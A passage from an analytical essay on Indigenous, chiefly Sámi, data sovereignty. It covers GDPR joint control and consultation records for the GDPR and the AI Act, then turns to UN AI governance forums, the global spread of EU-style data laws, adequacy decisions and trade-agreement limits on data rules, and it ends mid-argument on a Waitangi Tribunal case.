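Universities also often claim to own research data, and Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson see a possible conflict between this claim and SODA. The GDPR doesn't make a controller the owner of the data. But as controller, a university decides who gets access, and it has a reason to keep that power because it is responsible for breaches. Sámi ownership would also have limits, since an owner could not use SODA to override the GDPR rights of a participant who withdrew her consent.

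Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson suggest using a joint controller agreement to give Sámi communities a role within the GDPR. Article 26 allows two or more bodies to decide together on the purposes and means of processing. They must agree on who is responsible for what, and a data subject can exercise her rights against any of them. A Sámi health institution and a university could, for example, agree at the start of a new survey that neither would release data without the other's approval. The Sámi institution would then have a veto as a controller, which the university could not remove by changing its own policy.

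The suggestion comes without an example of a Sámi community that has signed such an agreement, and joint control has drawbacks. A joint controller must actually take part in the decisions, and it shares the liability. Under Article 82, someone harmed by a breach can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for it, and that controller must then recover the others' shares from them. A leak of thousands of health records could therefore ruin a small Sámi organisation. The GDPR's rules on joint control also stop applying once the data is anonymous, so the contract would need a separate clause to cover anonymous data.

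Storing the data in a Sámi archive would not by itself give the archive control over their use. If the archive acted only as the university's processor, it would have to follow the university's instructions. The GDPR also allows the reverse, with a Sámi institution as the controller and a university as its processor. The harder problems are paying for secure servers, lawyers and staff and, in Sweden, finding an institution with a mandate.

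### Missing statistics

Sámi institutions also have too little data about their own people. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, Norwegian censuses recorded who was Sámi, and the results informed assimilation policies and discriminatory research. Norway no longer breaks down official statistics by ethnicity. The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Sámi Statistics in Norway* (2020) attributes this to the difficulty of counting ethnic groups, concerns about privacy, and fear of further misuse.

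Official Sámi statistics mostly describe places rather than people. According to Statistics Norway's *Sami* (2026), 53,208 people lived in the northern districts covered by the Sámi Parliament's business grants on 1 January 2026, 18.3% fewer than in 1990. The population of the rest of Norway north of the Saltfjellet mountains grew by 13.7% over the same period. These figures don't show whether the Sámi population is shrinking, because many people in the grant area are not Sámi and many Sámi live elsewhere. If a Sámi family moves from the area to Oslo, for example, the figures show only that the area has lost residents.

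The Human Rights Institution found serious gaps in what Norway knows about Sámi health, disability, discrimination and exposure to violence. For example, there are no reliable national figures on how Sámi use public services, although such figures exist for immigrants. Sámi logut muitalit's *Samiske tall* adds self-reported data on Sámi language skills from the population register. These data help with planning schools but leave out people whose families lost the language under assimilation.

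Data protection law is not the main obstacle to collecting data on Sámi ethnicity. The director of Norway's data protection authority has confirmed that the law allows researchers to collect ethnic data with suitable safeguards. Australia and New Zealand publish detailed statistics on their Indigenous peoples, based on self-identification. In 2020, no European country with an Indigenous population did so.

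Some politicians in Norway's Sámi Parliament have supported recording Sámi ethnicity in public registers, while others oppose any official registration. The Human Rights Institution leaves the choice to the Sámi Parliament but points out that many of the risks already exist. For example, the Parliament's electoral roll is linked to the population register, and the public can view it before elections. That is true, but the roll lists only people who chose to join it. A register covering nearly all Sámi would be far more useful for planning, but also far more dangerous under a hostile government.

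In a 2025 speech at the UN, the president of the Sámi Parliament of Norway asked for better data and for Indigenous ownership of it (*Presideantta 1. sáhkavuorru EMRIP 18. sešuvnnas*). These demands are compatible. One option the Human Rights Institution suggests is helping Sámi institutions collect their own statistics. Voluntary surveys run by those institutions would provide less information than a full register, but the state would not have to keep a list of who is Sámi.

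### How far the Norwegian case generalises

Few peoples could copy Norway's arrangement unchanged, because the Sámi there have an elected parliament and a dedicated health research centre, and medical researchers were already used to seeking permission before starting work. *Indigenous Data in Sápmi* (Axelsson, Siri and Cocq, 2025) notes that conditions differ even within Sápmi. Much of the evidence also comes from people who run or advise the system, and it is stronger on how the rules work than on whether they have improved Sámi participants' lives or health.

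SAMINOR isn't typical even of Norwegian health research. Kvernmo's *Hvordan navigere mellom FAIR og CARE i samisk helseforskning* lists several other large surveys that contain Sámi data, including the Tromsø Study. SAMINOR's board has no authority over these surveys, so collective consent depends on researchers applying for it or data holders insisting on it.

The position is less settled outside health. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Indigenous Peoples and National Minorities* still treats the need for group consent as an open question. The health committee's remit also does not cover companies that train speech models on Sámi recordings. Maren Storslett (2026), of the Sámi Parliament's governing council, says in *Side event for Permanent Forum 2026* that data sovereignty should include the right to decide how others use Sámi information and cultural heritage, including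 in AI.

Other data holders could copy one part of the system without any change to the GDPR. For example, a university in Leiden that holds DNA from Quechua-speaking farmers could refuse to release it, even in anonymous form, unless a Quechua institution agreed. But the university would first have to find out which institution, if any, the farmers accept as their representative.

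## Who took part in writing the rules

People can take part in writing a law by being present, being heard or having a veto. They are present if they have a seat in the room or reply to a questionnaire, and they are heard if the text changes because of what they said. They have a veto if the text can't pass without their agreement. Norway's Sámi health research committee has this kind of power over projects, which it can turn down, but people who help to write a law rarely do. Most records show only who was present, which doesn't prove that those people influenced the text.

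Under Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a state that plans a law affecting Indigenous peoples must first consult them in good faith, through their own institutions, in order to obtain their consent. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, wrote in 2009 that it is not a general veto but that consent must be the aim of the consultation. On either reading, putting a questionnaire online and waiting for replies isn't enough.

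### The GDPR consultations

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, held two public consultations before it proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The first, in 2009, received 168 replies, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (2012). The second, in 2010–11, received 305, of which 54 came from citizens, 31 from public authorities and 220 from private organisations.

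That last group combines business associations with non-governmental organisations, so the totals don't show the share from business, which could be anything up to 72%. They also don't count Indigenous bodies or governments outside Europe separately, so a reply from a Sámi association or a Peruvian ministry would have been counted in one of the three groups. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) notes that 288 of the 305 replies were available online, so a researcher could search those for such replies.

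The Commission also held meetings by invitation, with member states' authorities in June 2010 and with companies, privacy groups and consumer organisations two days later. Its internal steering group included the departments for trade, development aid and foreign affairs, which could have raised the interests of people outside Europe, although they work for the EU.

Some ideas from a wider circle did reach the draft. According to the memorandum, the proposed article on transparency was inspired by the Madrid Resolution, a set of international privacy standards that data protection authorities endorsed in 2009. This influence came from regulators and not through the public consultation.

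It is hard to tell whether the replies influenced the GDPR. Businesses complained about having to notify regulators of their data processing, and the GDPR abolished the general duty to do so, but the regulators wanted a simpler system too. The research sector asked for exemptions for reusing data. The GDPR has such exemptions, but so did the 1995 directive it replaced. One citizen suggested that online companies email people a yearly summary of the data held on them, but this never became law. Another proposed a browser icon to show what was happening to people's data. The GDPR allows standard icons in privacy notices, but a group of privacy experts had made a similar suggestion.

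Copied wording is better evidence of influence on lawmakers. In 2013 LobbyPlag, a project by journalists and privacy campaigners, compared lobbying papers with amendments to the GDPR proposed by members of the European Parliament. It found amendments with passages copied word for word from companies such as Amazon and eBay. A copied passage shows that a member listened to a company, but many amendments fail, so it doesn't show that the company changed the law.

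### The AI Act consultations

The records for the AI Act are better. The Commission asked for views on its plans from 19 February to 14 June 2020, as the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page records. More than 1,250 contributions arrived from all over the world, according to Wahl (2020), in *Commission*. The memorandum that accompanied the proposed Act in April 2021 breaks down the 1,215 replies to the questionnaire:

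| Who replied | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| NGOs, trade unions and consumer groups | 160 | 13% |
| Universities and research institutes | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Europeans dominated this consultation, though businesses did not, at least by number of replies. Of the citizens who replied, 92% were from the EU and about 30 were from elsewhere. About 84% of business replies also came from the EU, and the other 56 or so could easily have come from Britain and the United States. The breakdown again has no category for Indigenous bodies, and it does not show how many of the 73 public authorities, if any, were in the Global South.

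After the Commission published its proposal, anyone could comment on the text. The Commission had received 304 pieces of feedback when the comment period closed on 6 August 2021, according to the lawyers Kirk, Righini and colleagues.

After the Act passed, the Commission consulted on how to interpret the banned practices and the definition of an AI system, and the mix of respondents was quite different. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies for the Commission. More than 47% came from industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI, and under 6% from ordinary citizens. Replies were concentrated in the EU's larger economies. CEPS warned that the consultation might not fully represent the people AI affects most.

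The subject probably explains part of this. The consultation had 88 questions, and the respondents debated the meaning of words like "adaptiveness" and "inference". Companies have lawyers to do this, but a person misjudged by emotion recognition software at work is unlikely to respond in this way, even though they may have a lot to say about the ban. The guidance still matters, because regulators and companies use it to determine which systems the bans cover.

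### Voters and people without a vote

Defenders of the EU can argue that it is not obliged to consult people outside the EU about its laws, just as nobody expects Kenya's parliament to consult French voters about a Kenyan data law. Members of the European Parliament answer to their voters, and the ministers in the Council answer to national parliaments. Foreign governments and Indigenous councils can reply to a consultation like anyone else. On this view, giving outsiders a vote would weaken the votes of the people who have to live under the whole of the law.

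Critics reply that people should have a say in rules that bind them or shape their lives. EU law binds a company in Nairobi that sells software in Europe, and it serves as a model for other countries' statutes. The strength of this argument depends on the case. A parliament that copies the GDPR can leave out what it doesn't like, unless it is under pressure to copy the whole. A visa applicant in Lagos can't reject the rules for the software that assesses her or vote against anyone who wrote them. Her claim to be heard is much stronger than that of a foreign company, which can at least decide not to sell in Europe.

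The defence is also weak for the Sámi, who live in Europe. Norway applies the GDPR but elects no members of the European Parliament and has no vote in the Council. The Norwegian state had some choice in adopting the law, but its agreement does not mean the Sámi agreed through their own institutions.

Sámi in Finland can vote in European elections, but there are only about 10,000 of them. Finland elects 15 of the Parliament's 720 members, or roughly one for every 370,000 residents, so the Sámi can't elect a member on their own. Equal votes are fair between individuals, but they don't give the Sámi a say as a people, which Article 19 is meant to secure.

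### The 118 countries and the Global Dialogue

International rules have no electorate of their own, so it matters more which governments help write them. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven.

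The 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's members. Only the seven G7 countries could have been party to all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. This makes the finding that only seven countries were party to them all less striking. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all of UNESCO's member states adopted. And it counts states, so it doesn't show whether the peoples within them took part. Canada is party to all seven initiatives, for example, but the Cree and the Inuit may have had no part in any of them.

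In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, including the 118. It met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue includes countries that were absent before, but it can only discuss AI governance, not adopt binding rules, so joining it doesn't give a country a say over the EU's AI Act or the OECD's principles.

Civil society groups from the South used the meeting to object to the whole direction of AI policy. In their *Joint statement* (2026), two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land and water for AI "without the voice and power to shape and benefit from this paradigm". Among other things, they wanted the Dialogue to commit to holding companies accountable and to a data governance framework that delivers "global equity".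 The Forum had also spoken at one of the online consultations for the Dialogue, so these groups were able to put their case, which many organisations cannot do.

### Who can afford to take part

In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a survey by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, only 17% of responding organisations said they try to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. CIVICUS identifies the respondents it quotes by number, and the numbers go as high as 201, so the sample was probably at least 200. Organisations interested in AI were presumably more likely to answer, in which case the true share would be lower than 17%.

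A low figure doesn't prove that anyone shut these organisations out, since a group that runs food banks may have other priorities. But other priorities are a less likely explanation for the third who want to take part and don't. Respondents mentioned a lack of money and of staff who understand the technology. A Ugandan organisation said it could not afford to attend the main forums on AI policy. Groups from the South also struggle to get visas for international meetings, and the discussions are mostly in English. Online access helps, but a respondent in South Sudan pointed out that connections there are poor.

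Some obstacles are political. An organisation in Afghanistan stays out of AI advocacy for its own safety, and others fear that their government will deregister them if they criticise its surveillance. In India, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders pay for work with AI companies or on regulation, but "cut you out" if you ask whether the police or welfare services need AI at all. If that is common, the groups that take part will tend to be those that want to improve AI systems rather than refuse them. For communities whose main demand is the right to refuse, this may matter more than how many groups take part.

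European groups had better conditions, with a parliament nearby that would receive them. CIVICUS mentions a coalition of 150 that worked on the AI Act, yet the final Act left out several of the bans on migration technology that campaigners had asked for. Brazilian groups had more success at home, where they helped defeat a bill with light rules that industry favoured. A stricter bill replaced it, but Congress has yet to pass it and companies are lobbying against it. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* recommends that the coalitions working on global AI governance themselves include more voices from the Global South.

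### The UN working group on data governance

The UN body with the most balanced membership deals with data rather than AI. It is a working group on principles of data governance, which the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up in 2025 at the General Assembly's request. It has 27 state members and 27 non-state members, according to IISD (2025), a research institute based in Canada. Seven of the states are African, six are from Asia and the Pacific, and five are from Latin America and the Caribbean. That makes 17 of the 27 states from the Global South, if China is counted and Japan is not.

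Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* lists the working group's non-state seats as eight each for business and civil society, seven for academia and four for the technical community. No seats are reserved for Indigenous peoples. An Indigenous expert could sit as an academic or for a civil society organisation, and outsiders can attend as observers and contribute. But this arrangement treats an Indigenous government as one more interest group, a mistake Carroll and colleagues warn against.

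The group's early meetings show that having a majority does not guarantee getting one's way. In May 2025 members argued over whether the terms of reference should repeat the language on equity and sustainable development that governments had already agreed in the group's mandate. Brazil, Indonesia, Ecuador, Canada and others wanted to keep it. The Gambia and civil society members also wanted explicit wording on imbalances of power. The United States opposed any reference to the UN's development goals and thought data governance should be a national matter.

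The group works by consensus. In July it settled the argument by agreeing on a short text that only refers to the relevant paragraph of its mandate. The United States kept the disputed words out of the document, and the Gambia did not get its wording in. But the idea remains, because the paragraph of the mandate asks for "equitable" arrangements.

Washington had also wanted any summary of disagreements to need everyone's approval, but it didn't get this. Where members can't agree, the chair may describe the different views in a note, without presenting any of them as the majority's or the minority's. A single member can therefore stop the group from calling something agreed, but can't keep it out of the report. Indigenous peoples don't have even this weak veto, because they have no member.

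Southern governments did gain influence over the agenda. The group split its work into four areas, each with one government and one non-government leader. The government leaders come from Tanzania, Indonesia, Brazil and Ecuador, and Brazil's area includes proposals for sharing the benefits of data. Two of the four non-government leaders come from business. After the first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died, the commission's bureau agreed to nominate a Brazilian ambassador as interim chair.

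The General Assembly asked for the group's report by its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The report can only make recommendations, so even a strong passage on Indigenous data would bind nobody until governments put it into a treaty or their own laws.

### The July 2026 panel

Indigenous peoples have much better access to the UN Expert Mechanism, whose seven members come from the world's seven Indigenous regions. Maren Storslett of Norway's Sámi Parliament spoke at its panel on AI in July 2026. According to Sametinget, she said Indigenous peoples are "largely underrepresented" in the national, regional and international processes that shape AI rules, standards and ethical frameworks.

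Storslett gave no figures, and the available records contain few, because the people who keep them rarely count Indigenous participants. The records are consistent with her statement, however. The UN working group has 54 members but no Indigenous seat, and the EU's published totals have no Indigenous category.

Storslett also asked for closer work with the EU, both to restrain companies and to make sure that new rules do not become "restrictive barriers". The Sámi University of Applied Sciences has an AI lab that builds tools for Sámi communities on a small budget. A documentation duty that a large company can easily meet could be a serious burden for a lab like this. A law that others write to protect the Sámi could therefore make it harder for them to develop their own technology.

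An Indigenous person on a panel may represent a government rather than an Indigenous people. Australia's speaker was a Kombumerri woman and a diplomat, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. She supported Indigenous data sovereignty and said Indigenous peoples must be decision-makers, but she was presenting her government's policy. A count of Indigenous speakers would include both her and Storslett, although only Storslett represented an institution that an Indigenous people had elected.

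The Expert Mechanism planned to use the discussion in its annual report to the Human Rights Council. So Indigenous representatives have their best chance of being heard in an advisory body, and they have no seats of their own in the bodies that negotiate rules. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, Park (2026) calls for recognition of Indigenous Peoples' "meaningful authority" over how others develop and use AI systems, which is far more than the seven minutes each panellist had to speak.

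### Canada's AI bill

Canada had promised its Indigenous peoples more than the EU ever has. A 2021 law requires the federal government to work with them to make federal laws consistent with the UN Declaration, including Article 19. But in June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, without first consulting the public.

The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations nationally, objected that the government had not consulted First Nations on the bill. It also wanted the law to respect their rights over their own data. Officials held many meetings, but only after the government had chosen the bill's structure and introduced it, so First Nations could only ask for changes to an existing draft.

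They had little prospect of forcing consultation through the courts. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their rights, such as approving a pipeline. But in *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this duty does not apply when ministers prepare a bill. It is less clear how far courts would use the 2021 law to require consultation at that stage.

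Proper consultation would have been difficult. Canada has more than 630 First Nations, as well as the Inuit and the Métis. The rights belong to the nations, so the Assembly can argue on their behalf but can't consent for them. A government that needed every nation's agreement might never pass an AI law. That is a fair argument against giving each nation a veto, but it doesn't justify drafting the bill before consulting them.

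The bill died in January 2025 because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, not because First Nations objected to it. A future government could draft an AI law in the same way.

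## How European data law spread, and on what terms

Most countries have passed a data protection law, usually modelled on European law, which is built around individuals. Lawmakers in countries such as Kenya and Brazil could have adapted that model to work for communities as well. For the most part they haven't, although they have changed many other parts of it.

### Counting the laws

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted their first law over the whole period, but the average since 2020 has been 5.4. Few countries still lack one, and Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. A community that wants a collective right in its country's data law will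 therefore usually need an amendment.

Simpson reports in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* that the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found privacy laws in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. These laws cover about 6.6 billion people, or 80% of humanity. The IAPP's total isn't directly comparable with counts of countries, since a jurisdiction can be a territory that is not a country.

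Africa has caught up quickly. In early 2020, half of its countries had a data protection law, according to UN figures in MLex's *Africa emerges as hot spot for new data protection laws*. By April 2026, 44 of 54 countries (81%) had one, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Only 37 countries had a working regulator, so at least seven had a law but no working regulator to enforce it.

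The poorest countries are further behind. At the end of 2021, 71% of all countries had a data protection law, but only 48% of the least developed countries did, according to *Least developed countries still lag behind in cyberlaw reforms* (2022) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The 48% figure is out of date because Tanzania, Malawi and Ethiopia have since passed laws. In the Pacific, UNCTAD (2025) found that no small island developing state had a full data protection law in force.

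These numbers are good evidence that the European model spread, but they don't show whether it protected anyone. UNCTAD's *Global Cyberlaw Tracker* records only whether a country has enacted a law, is drafting one or has supplied no data. It counts a country with a well-funded regulator the same way as a country whose law exempts the police, the army and the tax office.

### Two routes out of Brussels

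The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It works through companies and through governments.

Suppose a payments company in Singapore has customers in France and the Philippines. The GDPR obliges it to let the customers in France delete their data. Running two systems costs more than running one, so the company gives everybody the same delete button. The customers in the Philippines benefit, but EU law gives them no right to the button. If the company takes it away from them, any remedy has to come from Philippine law.

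Governments spread EU rules by passing similar laws, which give people rights they can enforce at home. CEPA, a think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, attributes this partly to concerns these countries share with Europe and partly to their wish to keep data flowing to and from it. The EU has a formal tool that rewards countries with easier data flows for adopting similar rules.

### How the EU decides that a country is adequate

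An adequacy decision is a ruling by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. If a German bank wanted a call centre in Nairobi to answer its customers' questions, and Kenya had no adequacy decision, the bank would usually have to sign standard data protection clauses with the call centre and check that Kenyan law didn't undermine them. With an adequacy decision, it could send customer data to Nairobi without these steps, as it can within the EU.

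To receive an adequacy decision, a country must offer data protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but it need not copy the GDPR word for word. The EU's Court of Justice set this standard, as Baker Botts' *EU Issues Adequacy Decision for Brazil* explains. Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the Commission must consider the rule of law, human rights, the authorities' access to data and whether the country has an independent regulator.

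The European Commission proposes an adequacy decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. The country under assessment negotiates but has no vote. The Commission can later suspend, amend or withdraw the decision. The European Parliament and the Council can ask it to do so if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice can annul a decision, as it did in 2015 and 2020 with two arrangements for the United States.

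In January 2024 the EU had 16 adequacy decisions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue*. They covered 15 countries and territories because the United Kingdom had two. Seven of the 15 were European, including Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands. Only Argentina and Uruguay were in the Global South.

Brazil became the third in January 2026. The Commission started the formal procedure on 5 September 2025, the Board adopted its opinion on 4 November and the decision took effect on 28 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*. The Commission will review it after four years. Brazil's regulator adopted a separate decision on the EU, and each decision is unilateral, according to Kennedys' *EU*, a law firm's guide to the transfers. Companies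 can now send data in both directions for business, administration and research without extra safeguards, as Kanstinger (2026) notes in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*.

Kenya will probably be the next country to receive an adequacy decision. On 16 November 2026, the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's data commissioner announced progress towards an adequacy partnership. *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) presents it as the first between the EU and an African country. *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that the technical talks have ended after two years of work, but both sides still have to adopt their decisions formally. Until they do, the German bank still needs its standard clauses.

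Kenya wants an EU adequacy decision for economic reasons, above all to attract outsourced office work. The Kenyan regulator's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (ODPC, 2024) predicts "immense economic benefits". The forecast comes from the body that was negotiating the deal, and the effect of adequacy is hard to isolate. The Commission announced in 2017 that it would favour countries with strong commercial ties to the EU for talks, and trade with those countries might have grown anyway. If a country's digital exports to the EU rose by 20% after a decision while those of similar countries without one rose by 15%, adequacy would explain about 5 percentage points of the growth. There are only three cases to study in the Global South, and Brazil's is less than a year old.

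Adequacy also mainly concerns data that arrives from Europe. Japan's general law fell short of the EU standard, so Japan added stricter rules for data from the EU and received its adequacy decision in 2019. Those rules did not cover data that companies collected from people in Japan. Kenya and Brazil have one law for everybody, so an independent regulator there should help residents as well as Europeans. But Article 45 does not require the Commission to consider whether a people controls data about itself. New Zealand and Canada hold adequacy decisions that did not require them to settle Māori or First Nations claims over data.

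### Five statutes

The data protection laws of Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, India and the Philippines cover about 2 billion people. These laws differ considerably in how far the government can influence the regulator and exempt itself from the law.

| Law | Who appoints the regulator | Main exemption for the state | Provision for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2019 | The president, with parliament's approval, for a single six-year term | Processing necessary for national security or the public interest | None in the Act |
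| Nigeria, 2023 | The president, for four years, renewable once | Security and criminal investigation, though basic principles still apply | None in the Act |
| Brazil, 2018 | The president, with the Senate's approval, for four years | Public security, defence and criminal investigation | Collective lawsuits |
| India, 2023 | The government, for two years, renewable | Any state body that the government names, on grounds such as security or public order | None in the Act |
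| Philippines, 2012 | The president, for three years, renewable once | Information that public bodies need for their legal functions | None in the Act, but a separate law covers Indigenous knowledge |

The GDPR has an exemption for national security, so including one is consistent with the European model. India's exemption goes much further because the government can remove a whole agency from the law by issuing a notification. Kenya's is short but vague, and an official could claim it for almost any government database by saying that the database serves the public interest.

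Kenya's regulator has the best formal protection from political pressure, because a commissioner who can't serve a second term has less reason to please the president. But members of India's board may want reappointment from the government whose ministries they have to judge. Appointment rules don't guarantee independence, and a regulator also needs money.

These weaknesses are common elsewhere in Africa. IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation* reports on a study by the campaign group Access Now, whose analyst Bridget Andere named the number of exemptions and regulators' lack of independence as the two main obstacles. Through exemptions, a government can adopt the European rules for companies without applying them to itself. Andere cited a 2020 Kenyan amendment that gave the security services new powers of access.

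All five countries kept the GDPR's focus on the individual. Brazil comes closest to providing for groups, because its law lets people defend their data rights in court "individually or collectively". Like representative actions in Europe, this lets people combine their claims, but it does not let an Indigenous people in the Amazon refuse a study of its members.

Some local changes matter to communities. India's law requires organisations that ask for consent to offer the request in any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, including Santali and Bodo, which many Adivasi people speak, but not Gondi, which has nearly three million speakers. India also lets a person nominate someone to use her data rights after her death, and in the Philippines her heirs can use them. Such rules might let an elder's family object to a company's use of her recorded voice after she dies, whereas most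 of her protection under the GDPR would end at her death. However, both countries exempt much research, and the rights pass to individuals, not to her people.

The Philippines protects Indigenous knowledge through a different law. Its Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 requires outsiders to get a community's free, prior and informed consent, under the community's own customary law, before they access biological resources on its ancestral lands or Indigenous knowledge about them. A botanist who wants to record which plants a community uses as medicine therefore needs its consent, even though the list of plants is not personal data. The Act predates the GDPR, and it suggests that a country can give communities control alongside an ordinary data protection law.

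Chile adopted a new data protection law close to the GDPR but, by its own account, still has no specific law that regulates Indigenous data "under a collective rights approach". The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples cited Chile's submission on this point in a draft study in May 2025, five months after Chile published the new law. A Honduran human rights body told the Expert Mechanism that Honduras lacks specific rules to ensure that Indigenous peoples can see data and information.

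### Imposed or chosen?

Critics see these laws as transplants that Europe imposed. Smith's *Should African states buy into Europe's data protection rules?* points out that adequacy would require African states to align their laws with the GDPR. Brussels hoped Kenya would be the first of a group. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya and the EU Align on Data Governance and AI* (2026) reports that an EU representative spoke openly about the EU's part in shaping Kenya's rules. The article argues that regulation carries assumptions about risk, privacy and control, which "do not always land cleanly" in another country. For example, a rule that relies on each person reading a privacy notice will do little for a family that shares one phone and has a member who can't read.

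Defenders see European data law as a tool that local lawmakers adopted for their own purposes. Kenya put a right to privacy in its constitution in 2010, long before any talks about adequacy, and India's Supreme Court recognised one in 2017. Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told Privacy Laws & Business that Kenya would make its own decision about the EU (*EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*). The EU's deputy ambassador, Ondrej Šimek, made a similar case when the talks began in 2024, describing them as building on what the two systems already had in common (*Opening remarks European Union Deputy Ambassador Ondrej Šimek*).

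The statutes support the defenders more than the critics. India's law has neither an independent regulator nor extra protection for data about ethnic origin, and it would have both if Europe had dictated it. The Philippines passed its law four years before the GDPR, though it drew on the EU's earlier directive. Kenya fits the critics' account best, because its law largely mirrors the GDPR and it wants European outsourcing work, but its government also added things that Europe hadn't asked for.

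Communities did not necessarily choose the European model just because local lawmakers did. Governments adapted it where their own interests were at stake, in security exemptions, appointments and the location of servers. They could also have added a collective right, and the EU's standard of equivalence would not obviously have prevented it. Europe is responsible for a model that leaves peoples out, but national governments are also responsible because they did not correct the omission.

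### More control for the state

Governments often call their power over data "data sovereignty", a term Indigenous peoples use for a different claim. *Protecting Policy Space for Indigenous Data Sovereignty Under International Digital Trade Law* (Mitchell and Samlidis, 2024) distinguishes between external and internal sovereignty. External sovereignty is a state's authority in relation to other states. Internal sovereignty is the authority of a group, such as an Indigenous people, in relation to the government or other groups within the same country.

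A law can give a state more power over foreign companies without giving people more control over their own data. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets a minister require certain processing to take place only on servers in Kenya, on grounds of the state's strategic interests or to protect revenue. Suppose an American company makes an app that herders in northern Kenya use to find pasture, and it stores their locations in Ireland. If the minister orders the company to move the data to Nairobi, Kenya gains power over the company, which is a real gain for a country that had little. But the herders still have no say in who sees where they graze their animals. If they are in a land dispute with the state, they may be worse off, because officials can reach a server in Nairobi more easily than one in Ireland.

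India's government can demand information from companies for the purposes of the data protection law, and it appoints the board that enforces the law. An earlier proposal to make ministries trustees of community data would have added to this imbalance of power in the government's favor.

In Cambodia, state officials rather than a foreign company collect data about Indigenous communities while handling their applications for land title. Open Development Cambodia's *Data protection in the context of indigenous peoples in Cambodia* (2022) warned that this data was "left without protection". Communities had to disclose a great deal about themselves to have their land recognised, with no legal assurance about what officials would do with the information. The study gave a hopeful view of the GDPR's influence on Cambodian practice. A GDPR-style law that covered the land offices would help individual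 applicants, but not the community as a body.

Communities would not necessarily do better with a weak state, because a government that can't regulate a company also can't order it to respect a people's decisions. National control is often a necessary step, but governments tend to stop there.

### Trade agreements that limit data rules

Even a government that wanted to go further might have signed away some of its freedom to do so in a trade agreement. Many recent agreements have a chapter on digital trade, which commonly bars states from stopping companies moving data across borders or making them store it locally. These rules aim to prevent protectionism, and they help small exporters, since a software company in Montevideo can't afford a data centre in every country where it has customers.

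*Data Governance*, from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, summarises a May 2026 paper that Rangel, Vipra and Wallach wrote for the centre. They compared three models: the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), the rules of the South American bloc Mercosur, and the agreement between the EU and New Zealand. The USMCA had the most sweeping limits on governments and the weakest exceptions. They also warn that such rules could make it harder to tax digital companies and hold AI companies accountable.

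The USMCA's ban on local storage requirements has no exception of its own for public policy, while the EU–New Zealand agreement lets each side adopt whatever safeguards for personal data it "deems appropriate", including rules on transfers. A country that signs the European version therefore has more freedom to pass a strict privacy law. That freedom mostly covers personal data, however, so protecting a map of shared pastures would require a different exception.

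The USMCA allows a state to take measures it considers necessary to fulfil its legal obligations to Indigenous peoples. Canada could use this clause to defend a rule that First Nations health records stay in Canada, if it could point to a legal obligation. The clause doesn't help a non-Indigenous farming village in Mexico, or a people whose claim over data the state hasn't recognized in law.

### The Waitangi Tribunal and Māori data

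Māori claimants tested such exceptions before New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal. The tribunal is a standing commission that investigates alleged state breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The case concerned the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific that New Zealand had joined in 2018. The claimants argued that its digital trade rules endangered their authority over Māori data and knowledge.

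To see what was at stake, suppose New Zealand required every company holding Māori health data to keep it in the country, under the supervision of a Māori body. A company from another member country complains that this breaks the ban on local storage rules, and its government starts a dispute. New Zealand would have several possible defences:

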